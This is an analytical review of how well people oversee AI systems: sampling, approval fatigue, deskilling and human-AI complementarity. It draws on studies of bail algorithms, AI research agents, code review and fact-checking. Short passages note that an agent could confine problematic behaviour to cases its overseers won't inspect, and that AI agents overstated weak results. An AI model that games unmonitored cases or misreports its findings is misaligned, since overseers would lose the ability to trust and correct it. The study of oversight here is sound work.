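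Judges' behavior around elections is more evidence that self-protection matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before standing for re-election, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed. Among the four conditions, the judges' intentions changed, while their knowledge and powers probably did not. A physician may face similar pressure if she has to explain why she overruled an AI that is usually right.

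### Experts who overrule good advice

The heart-sound trial also shows how false alarms can reduce accuracy. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, but the physicians using it were right only 81% of the time. The paper doesn't give their false alarm rate, meaning the share of right recommendations they overruled. From these figures, it must have been between about 10%, if they accepted every wrong recommendation, and about 21%, if they overruled every wrong one. That is at least about twice the 5% in the worked example.

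The best evidence from real decisions comes from a study of bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, then recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

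It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers got around this by using the court's more or less random assignment of judges to cases. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the behaviour of those defendants shows roughly how everyone below that score would behave if released. The researchers extrapolated from these judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge wouldn't look worse simply for releasing more people.

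Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones.

This algorithm was a simple points system based on things like age, past convictions and pending charges. It was nowhere near expert level as a judge, but it predicted misconduct better than most judges, and that was enough to make their vetoes harmful on average. The comparison assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law required. A judge who released someone out of compassion would count as a poor predictor. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that judges' other motives explain the whole difference.

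The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and they seem to have made good use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

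This suggests that an expert can still improve on a system that predicts better than she does if she has relevant information that it lacks. For example, a physician who has just spoken to a patient may know that he can't swallow tablets. Her veto is then worth more than her general accuracy would imply, but it would lose this advantage if the AI also had access to the conversation.

Giving a veto only to people who use it well is difficult because they are hard to identify. The court had about 600 cases per judge on average, but the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to determine who belonged to the better group. The two groups had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Identifying the better experts would probably be even harder in a hospital with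 fewer cases per physician and outcomes that take years to appear.

### When experts rejected an AI's research

Expert rejection worked well in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the underlying model, additional computing power and web access, but couldn't see the original paper. Each original paper's authors then graded the agent's version as if reviewing it for a conference.

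The reviewers rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had completed all the engineering without help, but they had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. The reviewers complained that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence and that the writing made it hard to see what mattered.

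These reviewers were unusually well placed to judge the work. They had worked on the same questions for months, and the review itself took days. Conference reviewers generally have much less to go on. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. An expert's veto on research is therefore probably much less reliable when the expert has only a few hours and general knowledge of the field.

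The study also provides little evidence about false alarms, because neither agent wrote a paper that deserved acceptance. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. If an agent had found a better approach than theirs, they might have rejected it too. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these possible biases, but consider the papers so poor that the verdict isn't in doubt.

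That seems right, especially since AI reviewers had raised many of the same problems before the human experts saw the papers. The agents had AI tools review their drafts through dozens of rounds of revision, and these reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction, and the AI reviewers had no power to stop them. In this case, the human experts contributed authority as well as knowledge.

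All of these results came from systems below expert level at research. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. The researchers plan to test newer models. As the papers improve, the authors' rejections will become more informative about false alarms, but it will become harder to know whether the authors are right.

### Is a veto worth keeping if it lowers accuracy?

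Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policy documents from around the world. According to a summary in Laux's 2023 paper *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Green concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight functions these policies assign to them. Green's more serious charge is that oversight policies can legitimise flawed systems. A hospital might hesitate to buy an AI that often makes dangerous mistakes, but feel comfortable buying it if a physician signs every plan. If the physician can't recognise the mistakes, requiring her signature makes the hospital more willing to buy the AI but doesn't make patients much safer.

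Patients may be reassured for the same bad reason. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was in the loop. The choice of overseer is also odd. Sterz and colleagues point out that organisations often adopt AI to overcome the imperfections of human experts, then ask those same experts to oversee it.

Laux lists legitimacy, accountability, dignity and human autonomy among the purposes of oversight, so accuracy isn't the only reason for an expert's veto. A patient may reasonably want a person to answer for her treatment, even if a machine would choose it slightly better. But the argument from accountability is weaker if moral responsibility requires access to the relevant knowledge, because a physician who can't judge the plan then isn't in a position to answer for it, even if it would be convenient to blame her.

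A veto gives an expert the power to stop an AI system, which is useful in situations that average accuracy doesn't capture. In the heart-sound trial, physicians' involvement lowered accuracy from 90% to 81% when the AI worked well, but raised it from 0% to 58% when the AI failed completely.

If the AI had only these two states and every error mattered equally, it would have to be in the failed state about 13% of the time for the physicians' veto to prevent as many errors as it caused. Few hospitals would keep using a system that failed so often. The case for the veto is much stronger if errors in the failed state do far more damage, or if physicians overrule the AI less often while it is working. It is also stronger if the AI might be pursuing something other than the patient's health, because its past accuracy would then be a poor guide to what it does next. In all these cases, the physician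 doesn't need to be a better diagnostician than the AI, but she does need to recognise that something has gone wrong.

Giving a person the final say may also be a mistake in some settings. Laux notes that some aircraft manufacturers have built automated flight systems that can override the pilot to prevent human error, while others let the pilot override the automation. The choice depends partly on whether there is a safe state to stop in. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but a hospital can usually go back to treating patients without the AI, at least while its physicians still have the skill to do so.

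If a veto is kept as a power to stop, who should hold it depends on what needs to be stopped. A physician who rejects a plan protects one patient, but the hospital may need to suspend the whole system. In the heart-sound trial, only 6 of 48 physicians noticed without prompting that the AI had deteriorated, even though each had just seen it give ten wrong answers in a row. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect such failures because they can monitor results across many patients. Someone with access to those results could hold the power to suspend the AI, while physicians keep their veto over individual plans.

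This arrangement would answer part of Green's objection, provided the hospital doesn't treat the physicians' signatures as evidence that the plans are sound. According to Sterz and colleagues, critics of current policies want evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone requires them to. A hospital could gather such evidence by mixing known faulty plans into the physicians' normal work, with a safeguard to keep those plans from reaching patients. It would have to count how many faulty plans the physicians block and how many sound ones.

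## What happens when there is more to review than people can read?

A physician who needs ten minutes to check a treatment plan can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If the hospital's AI writes 480 plans a day, she can check one in ten properly or spend a minute on each. The first leaves most plans unread, and the second raises her miss rate. Either way, more faulty plans reach patients, even though neither she nor the AI has become less competent.

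A better AI makes her job harder in another way. If the share of faulty plans falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, she comes across about one a month instead of about five a day, but she still has to read the 900th sound plan as suspiciously as the first.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologists knew about this problem long before hospitals had AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes chemical plants and flight decks, where engineers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. It cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people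 can write down numbers without taking them in, just as physicians can sign off without taking in what they are approving.

The operator's skills also fade when he doesn't use them. He takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have those skills.

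Bainbridge also described the "impossible task" of overseeing a machine that outperforms the overseer. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, a person can check only whether those decisions seem acceptable, and it is unclear what to base that check on.

She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

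### A company that doubled its output

Software companies now have this problem on a large scale. Programmers propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which a colleague usually reviews before the changes take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

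The company roughly reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
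| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number he approved without comment roughly doubled. The shares and the growth in volume together imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers were each doing about as much detailed reviewing as before, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

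It is harder to tell whether the code got worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a fault before undoing the change, so a shortage of attention could hide some of the damage that the shortage itself causes.

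A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, perhaps because an automated review had already caught the obvious problems. The study adjusted for author, month and size and found that, after the goal was set, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion. The study shows that human attention per change fell, but it doesn't show how many more faults got through.

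Reviewers' attention can also fall while the official review rate stays the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* includes an analysis of open-source AI projects between early 2024 and mid-2026. Among regular users' pull requests with no sign of AI use, the share that received a human review stayed at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their earlier rate. Among those with signs of AI use, comments fell to 36% of the 2024 rate.

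### Letting a model read everything

OpenAI has dealt with the volume of code by having a model read it first. In a November 2025 talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that a model reviewed every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews were positive.

That figure gives some indication of how useful the model's comments are, but it doesn't measure how many faults the model misses. The model's designers have to trade off one against the other. When asked for every possible issue, GPT-5 found more real problems but also raised many false alarms. When asked for only the most serious ones, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more real problems. Developers tend to ignore a reviewer that is often wrong, so a system they like may find fewer faults than it could.

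Even a correct comment can take a long time to check. Trębacz recalled several times when she thought the model was wrong about her own code and needed about an hour of investigation to realise it was right. A reviewer with five minutes would have dismissed those comments.

Trębacz also said that people were starting to rely on the model's approval as a sign that code was safe to release. OpenAI tracked how often problems still got through, and she said this was not yet a prominent issue. But the same model, Codex, both wrote and reviewed code, so if developers stopped checking the code themselves, its review might miss the same kinds of mistakes it made when writing.

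### Habitual approval

When an AI agent asks permission before each action, its user has to approve or reject a long series of small requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, which suggests that approval fatigue is common.

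An approval rate of 97% would be fine if at least 97% of the requests were safe, which they may well be. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each used the agent on a programming task. During each task, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

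These testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that permission requests worked badly, because it was announcing a product that replaces most of them with an automated check. The announcement doesn't give the rate at which testers rejected safe commands. Even so, the miss rate is so high that real users could be several times more careful and still approve many dangerous commands.

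Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Some of the plan rejections probably reflect preferences about how to do the work rather than safety concerns, but the higher rate suggests that people still exercise judgement when a decision is big enough to be worth thinking about.

Many users had already opted out of making the small decisions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, so those sessions lacked the human tier that the product provided.

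Habit may also make people worse at noticing errors when they do look. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on AI assistance that gives direct answers. People relied on it more over time, and when it later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors.

### Do overseers lose their skill?

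The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

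According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). However, the researchers did not randomly assign the use of AI, so the change could also reflect different patients, seasonal variation or some other trend.

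A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
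| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced group performed significantly better with the AI than before, but neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it. These results do not rule out a small decline, but for experienced endoscopists they are hard to reconcile with a decline as large as the one in Poland. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also describes a "reassuring signal" in a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues.

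One possible explanation for the Norwegian result is that the experienced group never came to depend on the AI because it never helped them. Endoscopists also still do the whole examination themselves when they use this kind of AI, whereas a physician who stops writing treatment plans or a programmer who stops writing code gives up much more practice. *Comprehension Audits* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which AI use impaired code reading and debugging among developers learning a new programming library. Those developers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one, but the finding supports Bainbridge's concern about the next generation of overseers.

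### Oversight that wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these concerns into a stronger claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an AI agent takes sustained attention, scepticism and knowledge of the task, and they argue that long use of agents weakens all three. They add that users usually have to pursue their own goals while assessing the safety of each step the agent takes.

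They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers may treat approvals as evidence that an agent did well and train later versions on them. If tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training can produce more of those summaries, which weakens the next round of oversight further. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a potential risk, not a measured effect.

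Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

- **Strategic friction** makes people think before they approve, for example by asking a physician to record her own decision before she sees the AI's.
- **Decision design** saves attention for choices that need it. An agent might act freely within fixed limits and present related actions together for review.
- **Behavioural monitoring** looks for signs of poor review, such as approvals that get faster while the work gets harder. It also includes planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them.
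- **Training** includes regular practice at the task without AI.
- **Workload rules** set breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- **Role design** gives oversight to people with the right expertise, and doesn't reward them for approving more.

Several of these have problems. In the heart-sound trial, asking physicians to decide before they saw the AI's advice did not protect them from it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. Planted errors are also risky if Bainbridge was right that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. The hospital could reduce that risk by telling physicians in advance that some faults are tests.

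The remedies also take time, which is already short. If the physician works out her own plan before reading the AI's, she may get through 20 plans a day instead of 48. Friction and practice are therefore realistic only if the hospital also cuts the number of plans she has to judge. That makes decision design the most promising group. The difference between how Claude Code users respond to plans and how they respond to individual permission requests is some evidence for it.

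Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that users have to authorise an agent's actions, which is harder than evaluating a search result, and that agents' abilities are changing too fast for people to catch up. The Norwegian trial partly supports the objection on lasting loss of skill. The objection is weaker on approval fatigue, which appeared within a single session in Anthropic's experiment.

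### What a random sample can prove

When there is too much output to read, reviewers usually check a random sample carefully, which catches few of the errors but lets them estimate how often the AI fails.

Suppose a share *p* of all plans is faulty and the reviewer recognises every fault. The probability that *n* randomly chosen plans are all sound is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If 1% of plans are faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of 300 is about 5%. So if a physician reviews 300 plans and finds no faults, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* plans has no faults, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*. One fault in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

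A bound of 1% may be far too weak for an AI that writes 480 plans a day, because it still allows nearly five faulty plans daily. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are faulty requires reviewing about 30,000 plans and finding no faults. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take one physician 5,000 hours, or nearly three years. The hospital would probably have replaced the AI by then, and would have to start again because the new version might fail at a different rate.

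Those numbers hold only if the reviewer never misses a fault. If she catches only a share *h*, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *h*), so 300 clean reviews by someone who misses half of the faults support a bound of 2% on the failure rate, not 1%. The last column of this table uses the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, though a careful auditor should do much better.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed if she catches all faults | If she catches half | If she catches 13.6% |
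|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 | 220,000 |

The hospital could estimate *h* by planting faults, but only for kinds of fault that someone knows how to plant. For an error that no physician would recognise, *h* is zero.

Sampling works best when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits* proposes it to check whether researchers at AI companies understand the work their AI systems produce. If they lack that understanding in a quarter of projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. A failure rate of 5% requires 90 audits for the same chance. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure they examine and that failures in different projects are independent. For lower failure rates, the paper recommends also auditing projects that show warning signs.

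A low average failure rate can hide serious failures in a small group. Suppose the AI writes 10,000 plans, 100 of them for transplant patients, and it gets 20 of the transplant plans wrong and everything else right. The overall failure rate is 0.2%, so the claim that it is below 1% is true, yet one transplant patient in five gets a faulty plan. A random sample of 300 plans would contain about three for transplant patients, and would have a slightly better than even chance of containing no faulty plans.

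The hospital can address this by sampling each important group separately. A random sample of 14 of the 100 transplant plans would have a better than 95% chance of including a faulty one, or a physician could check all 100. The selection within each group should also be unpredictable, because Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine problematic behaviour to those cases.

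Separate sampling requires someone to know in advance which groups matter. If the AI fails on patients with a rare combination of conditions that nobody thought to list, the hospital can find the problem only if some of those patients turn up in its general sample and a physician recognises what is wrong with their plans.

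## When does joint review by a human and an AI beat either alone?

A hospital can have a physician check treatment plans, have an AI verifier check them, or use both. Using both is the most accurate option only if the pair does better than the better of the two alone, which researchers call complementarity. Suppose the physician judges 80% of plans correctly alone, the verifier 90%, and the two together 86%. The physician does better with the verifier's help, but the hospital would make fewer mistakes by using the verifier alone.

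The hospital can combine human and AI review in two main ways. It can divide the cases, so that the verifier's judgement stands for some plans and the physician's for others, or it can give the physician an AI assistant that gathers evidence or points out possible faults, and let her make the decision. It can also do both.

### Dividing the cases

Dividing the cases helps only if the hospital can identify a set of cases on which the physician is still the better judge. Even if the verifier misjudges 5 plans in 100 and she would have judged 4 of those correctly, the hospital can't use her knowledge until it can tell which plans to give her.

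The improvement over using the AI for everything is

*gain = s × (H − A)*

where *s* is the share of cases that go to the human, *H* is her accuracy on those cases and *A* is the AI's accuracy on the same cases. Accuracy on the remaining cases doesn't matter, because the AI judges them either way.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Human and AI raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini chatbot's answers to real users were factually accurate. Three trained fact-checkers voted on each sentence to establish the correct verdict. The AI rater was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained to break a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. The human raters were 475 crowd workers with no particular skill in checking facts.

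The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

To decide which sentences to give to people, the researchers ran the AI 50 times on each one and discarded badly formatted runs. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that gave that verdict became its confidence. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the human majority vote replaced the AI's answer. The middle row below can be calculated from the other two.

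| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | Human majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The human share was 280 of 1,918 verdicts (14.6%), and people were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on those. This raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points (14.6% × 10.8), from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts.

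People also found these 280 low-confidence sentences harder than the rest, but the AI's accuracy fell much further than theirs. Handing the sentences to people improved the results only because of that difference. If the AI had been correct on 75% of them, handing them over would have made the results worse, even though the AI would still have been unsure.

The reported gain is probably slightly too high because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on. However, joint review also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds, so an improvement doesn't require exactly the right one.

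The AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. No person reviewed those sentences, so, as with any escalation rule, human review could not correct the errors in them.

### What to show the human

Jain and colleagues then tried to make people better at judging the low-confidence sentences by giving them the AI's help. It wasn't clear this would work, since the AI was worse than people at judging these sentences. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's output, and a tenth saw none.

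Only one version of the assistant significantly improved accuracy. It showed the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected as evidence, but none of its reasoning, verdicts or confidence scores. Raters who saw this were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without help.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
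|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is not in the paper, but it follows from the other figures. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did very well when the AI was right, but worse than chance when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled out most of the benefit.

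Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused significant over-reliance, even though the score was low for all of these sentences and fairly well calibrated. A rater who sees "inaccurate, 60%" can still accept that answer without doing any work. If she sees the evidence without a verdict, she has to draw the conclusion herself, and the quotations can be useful even when the AI misinterpreted them.

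Raters relied too much on the AI even though the interface warned them in several places that its output could be misleading. In a separate test, the researchers offered a bonus worth an hour's pay to raters who were right at least 80% of the time. The bonus made unassisted raters somewhat more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

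Dividing the cases between the AI and people also changes which kind of help is best. On a random sample of sentences, the AI's verdict would be right nearly nine times in ten, so following it would usually be sensible. On the sentences sent to people, it was right only six times in ten. A hospital that tests an assistant on all its treatment plans could therefore choose a version that misleads physicians on the difficult plans they review.

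To measure the effect on the whole system, the researchers gave the evidence to a larger group and took a majority vote. The vote was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. The advantage over the AI rose from 10.8 to 24 points, and accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%.

Every form of assistance slowed raters down, and those who saw evidence spent much longer on each sentence than those without help. A physician with 480 plans a day would find this hard to accept unless the hospital sent her only a small share of them.

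### Why the benefit faded

In a later round of experiments, the same pool of raters had become better at the task. Individuals working without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Dividing the cases between the AI and unassisted raters still worked, with a combined accuracy of 90.3%. But adding evidence raised this only to 90.5%, and it no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences.

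Showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, now reduced accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The assistant's verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time, as before, so following them blindly would have lowered a new rater's accuracy by about 7 points and a practised rater's by nearly 14.

It is less clear why the evidence stopped helping. Practised raters may have learned to find good sources themselves. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the earlier benefit may also have come from practice, because the group that brought the system to 91.3% included people who had taken part before. The best evidence for the assistant is therefore the earlier comparison between separate groups, in which accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%.

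The paper calls complementarity a "moving target". A hospital that tested its AI assistant only once, when its physicians were new to the job, might keep using it long after it had become a distraction. The hospital would also have to change which cases go to humans and which go to the AI whenever the AI improved.

### How often do combinations win?

The fact-checking result is unusual. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the spread of the scores, giving a measure called Hedges' *g*. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

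| Combination compared with | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where the human was stronger | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better partner alone. Much depended on which partner was stronger. In a study that used the same setup for several tasks, people identified birds from photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

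Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Someone who can recognise most birds will notice when the AI misidentifies one, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one will overrule the AI in the wrong cases. The human had the final say in more than 95% of the systems they examined.

Joint review of AI systems above expert level falls in the group where the combination usually loses. But the fact-checking experiment shows a way around this. The AI was stronger on the full set of sentences, so the researchers found a subset on which people were stronger and asked for human judgement only there. Only three of the 106 experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to humans and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

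The 2024 analysis also found that human-AI combinations did better at creating content than at choosing between fixed options. Review is mostly choosing, because the reviewer accepts or rejects existing work. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. This fits the fact-checking results, in which explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

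Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots, but a follow-up by the same researchers didn't find better results with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Combinations again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.35). Excluding outliers reduced the shortfall to −0.20.

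The −0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments because most studies didn't measure how well the AI did alone. AI agents did nearly all the screening and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better when humans and AI divided the work, which supports the approach in the fact-checking study. But the researchers treat this finding as exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

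An average over many experiments can't show whether joint review would work in a given hospital, but it does shift the burden of proof. Anyone who proposes to combine a physician with a stronger AI should compare the pair with the AI alone, as well as with the physician alone.

### Sandwiching

Comparing joint review with review by a human or an AI alone is particularly difficult when the AI is very capable, because researchers can't measure how well people oversee a system if nobody can tell whether its answers are right. Sandwiching, a technique Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get correct answers with the model's help, as future overseers would with a system that knows more than they do. Experts take no part until the end, when they assess how well the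 non-experts did.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* tested joint review in 2022. Participants could chat with an unreliable language model while answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test whose texts they didn't have time to read in full. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people without its help. Bowman and his co-authors called the setup a trivial baseline, so more elaborate methods could be expected to do better still.

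*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to help reviewers by commenting on faults in computer code. When the code contained naturally occurring errors made by a language model, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's comments to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, even though most of that data wasn't code.

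The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a contractor and a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone, but made fewer of these false reports. Whether that counts as complementarity depends on how much false reports matter. The human is well worth having if a developer spends an hour investigating each imaginary bug, but the hospital's software team could use the critic alone if its only goal is to let no serious bug through.

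### The case against the early results

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, offer a less encouraging explanation for the success of the 2022 experiment. Participants may have answered a question themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

This could produce an impressive result without anyone scrutinising the model. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and knows which 30 they are. The model gets 65% of any group of questions right. If she answers her 30 and copies the model on the other 70, she gets about 76 right, while the model alone gets 65. Without the model, she would get about 48 by guessing on the other 70, with four options per question. But if a newer model also knows the answers to her 30 questions, she adds nothing. The cases are divided as before, except that the participant divides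 them using her own confidence instead of the AI's.

To test this explanation, Recchia and colleagues examined the conversations from the original experiment. On MMLU, participants who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. A second dataset from the same researchers showed a larger difference, 3.6 against 5.8. If participants had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the model, one might expect longer conversations to produce more right answers.

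This evidence is suggestive, but people probably also talk longer about harder questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. On QuALITY, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy, so the explanation may not apply there.

The group's own experiments provide stronger evidence. They used questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know anything the model didn't. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly 75% of them correctly.
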